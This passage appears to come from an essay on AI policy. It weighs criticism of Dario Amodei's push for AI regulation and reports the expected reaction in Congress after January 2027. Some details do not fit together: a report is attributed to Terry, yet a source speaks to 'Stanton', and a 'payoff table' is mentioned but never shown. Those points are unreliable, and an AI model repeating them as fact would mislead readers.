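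Critics who want more regulation also distrust Amodei as an advocate for it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei complained about. Anthropic's lead is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but not to reject them, since a company can ask for a good law for selfish reasons. In the payoff table, both firms earn more under an effective inspector than when both race.

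Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats, who would need many Republican votes to override a veto.
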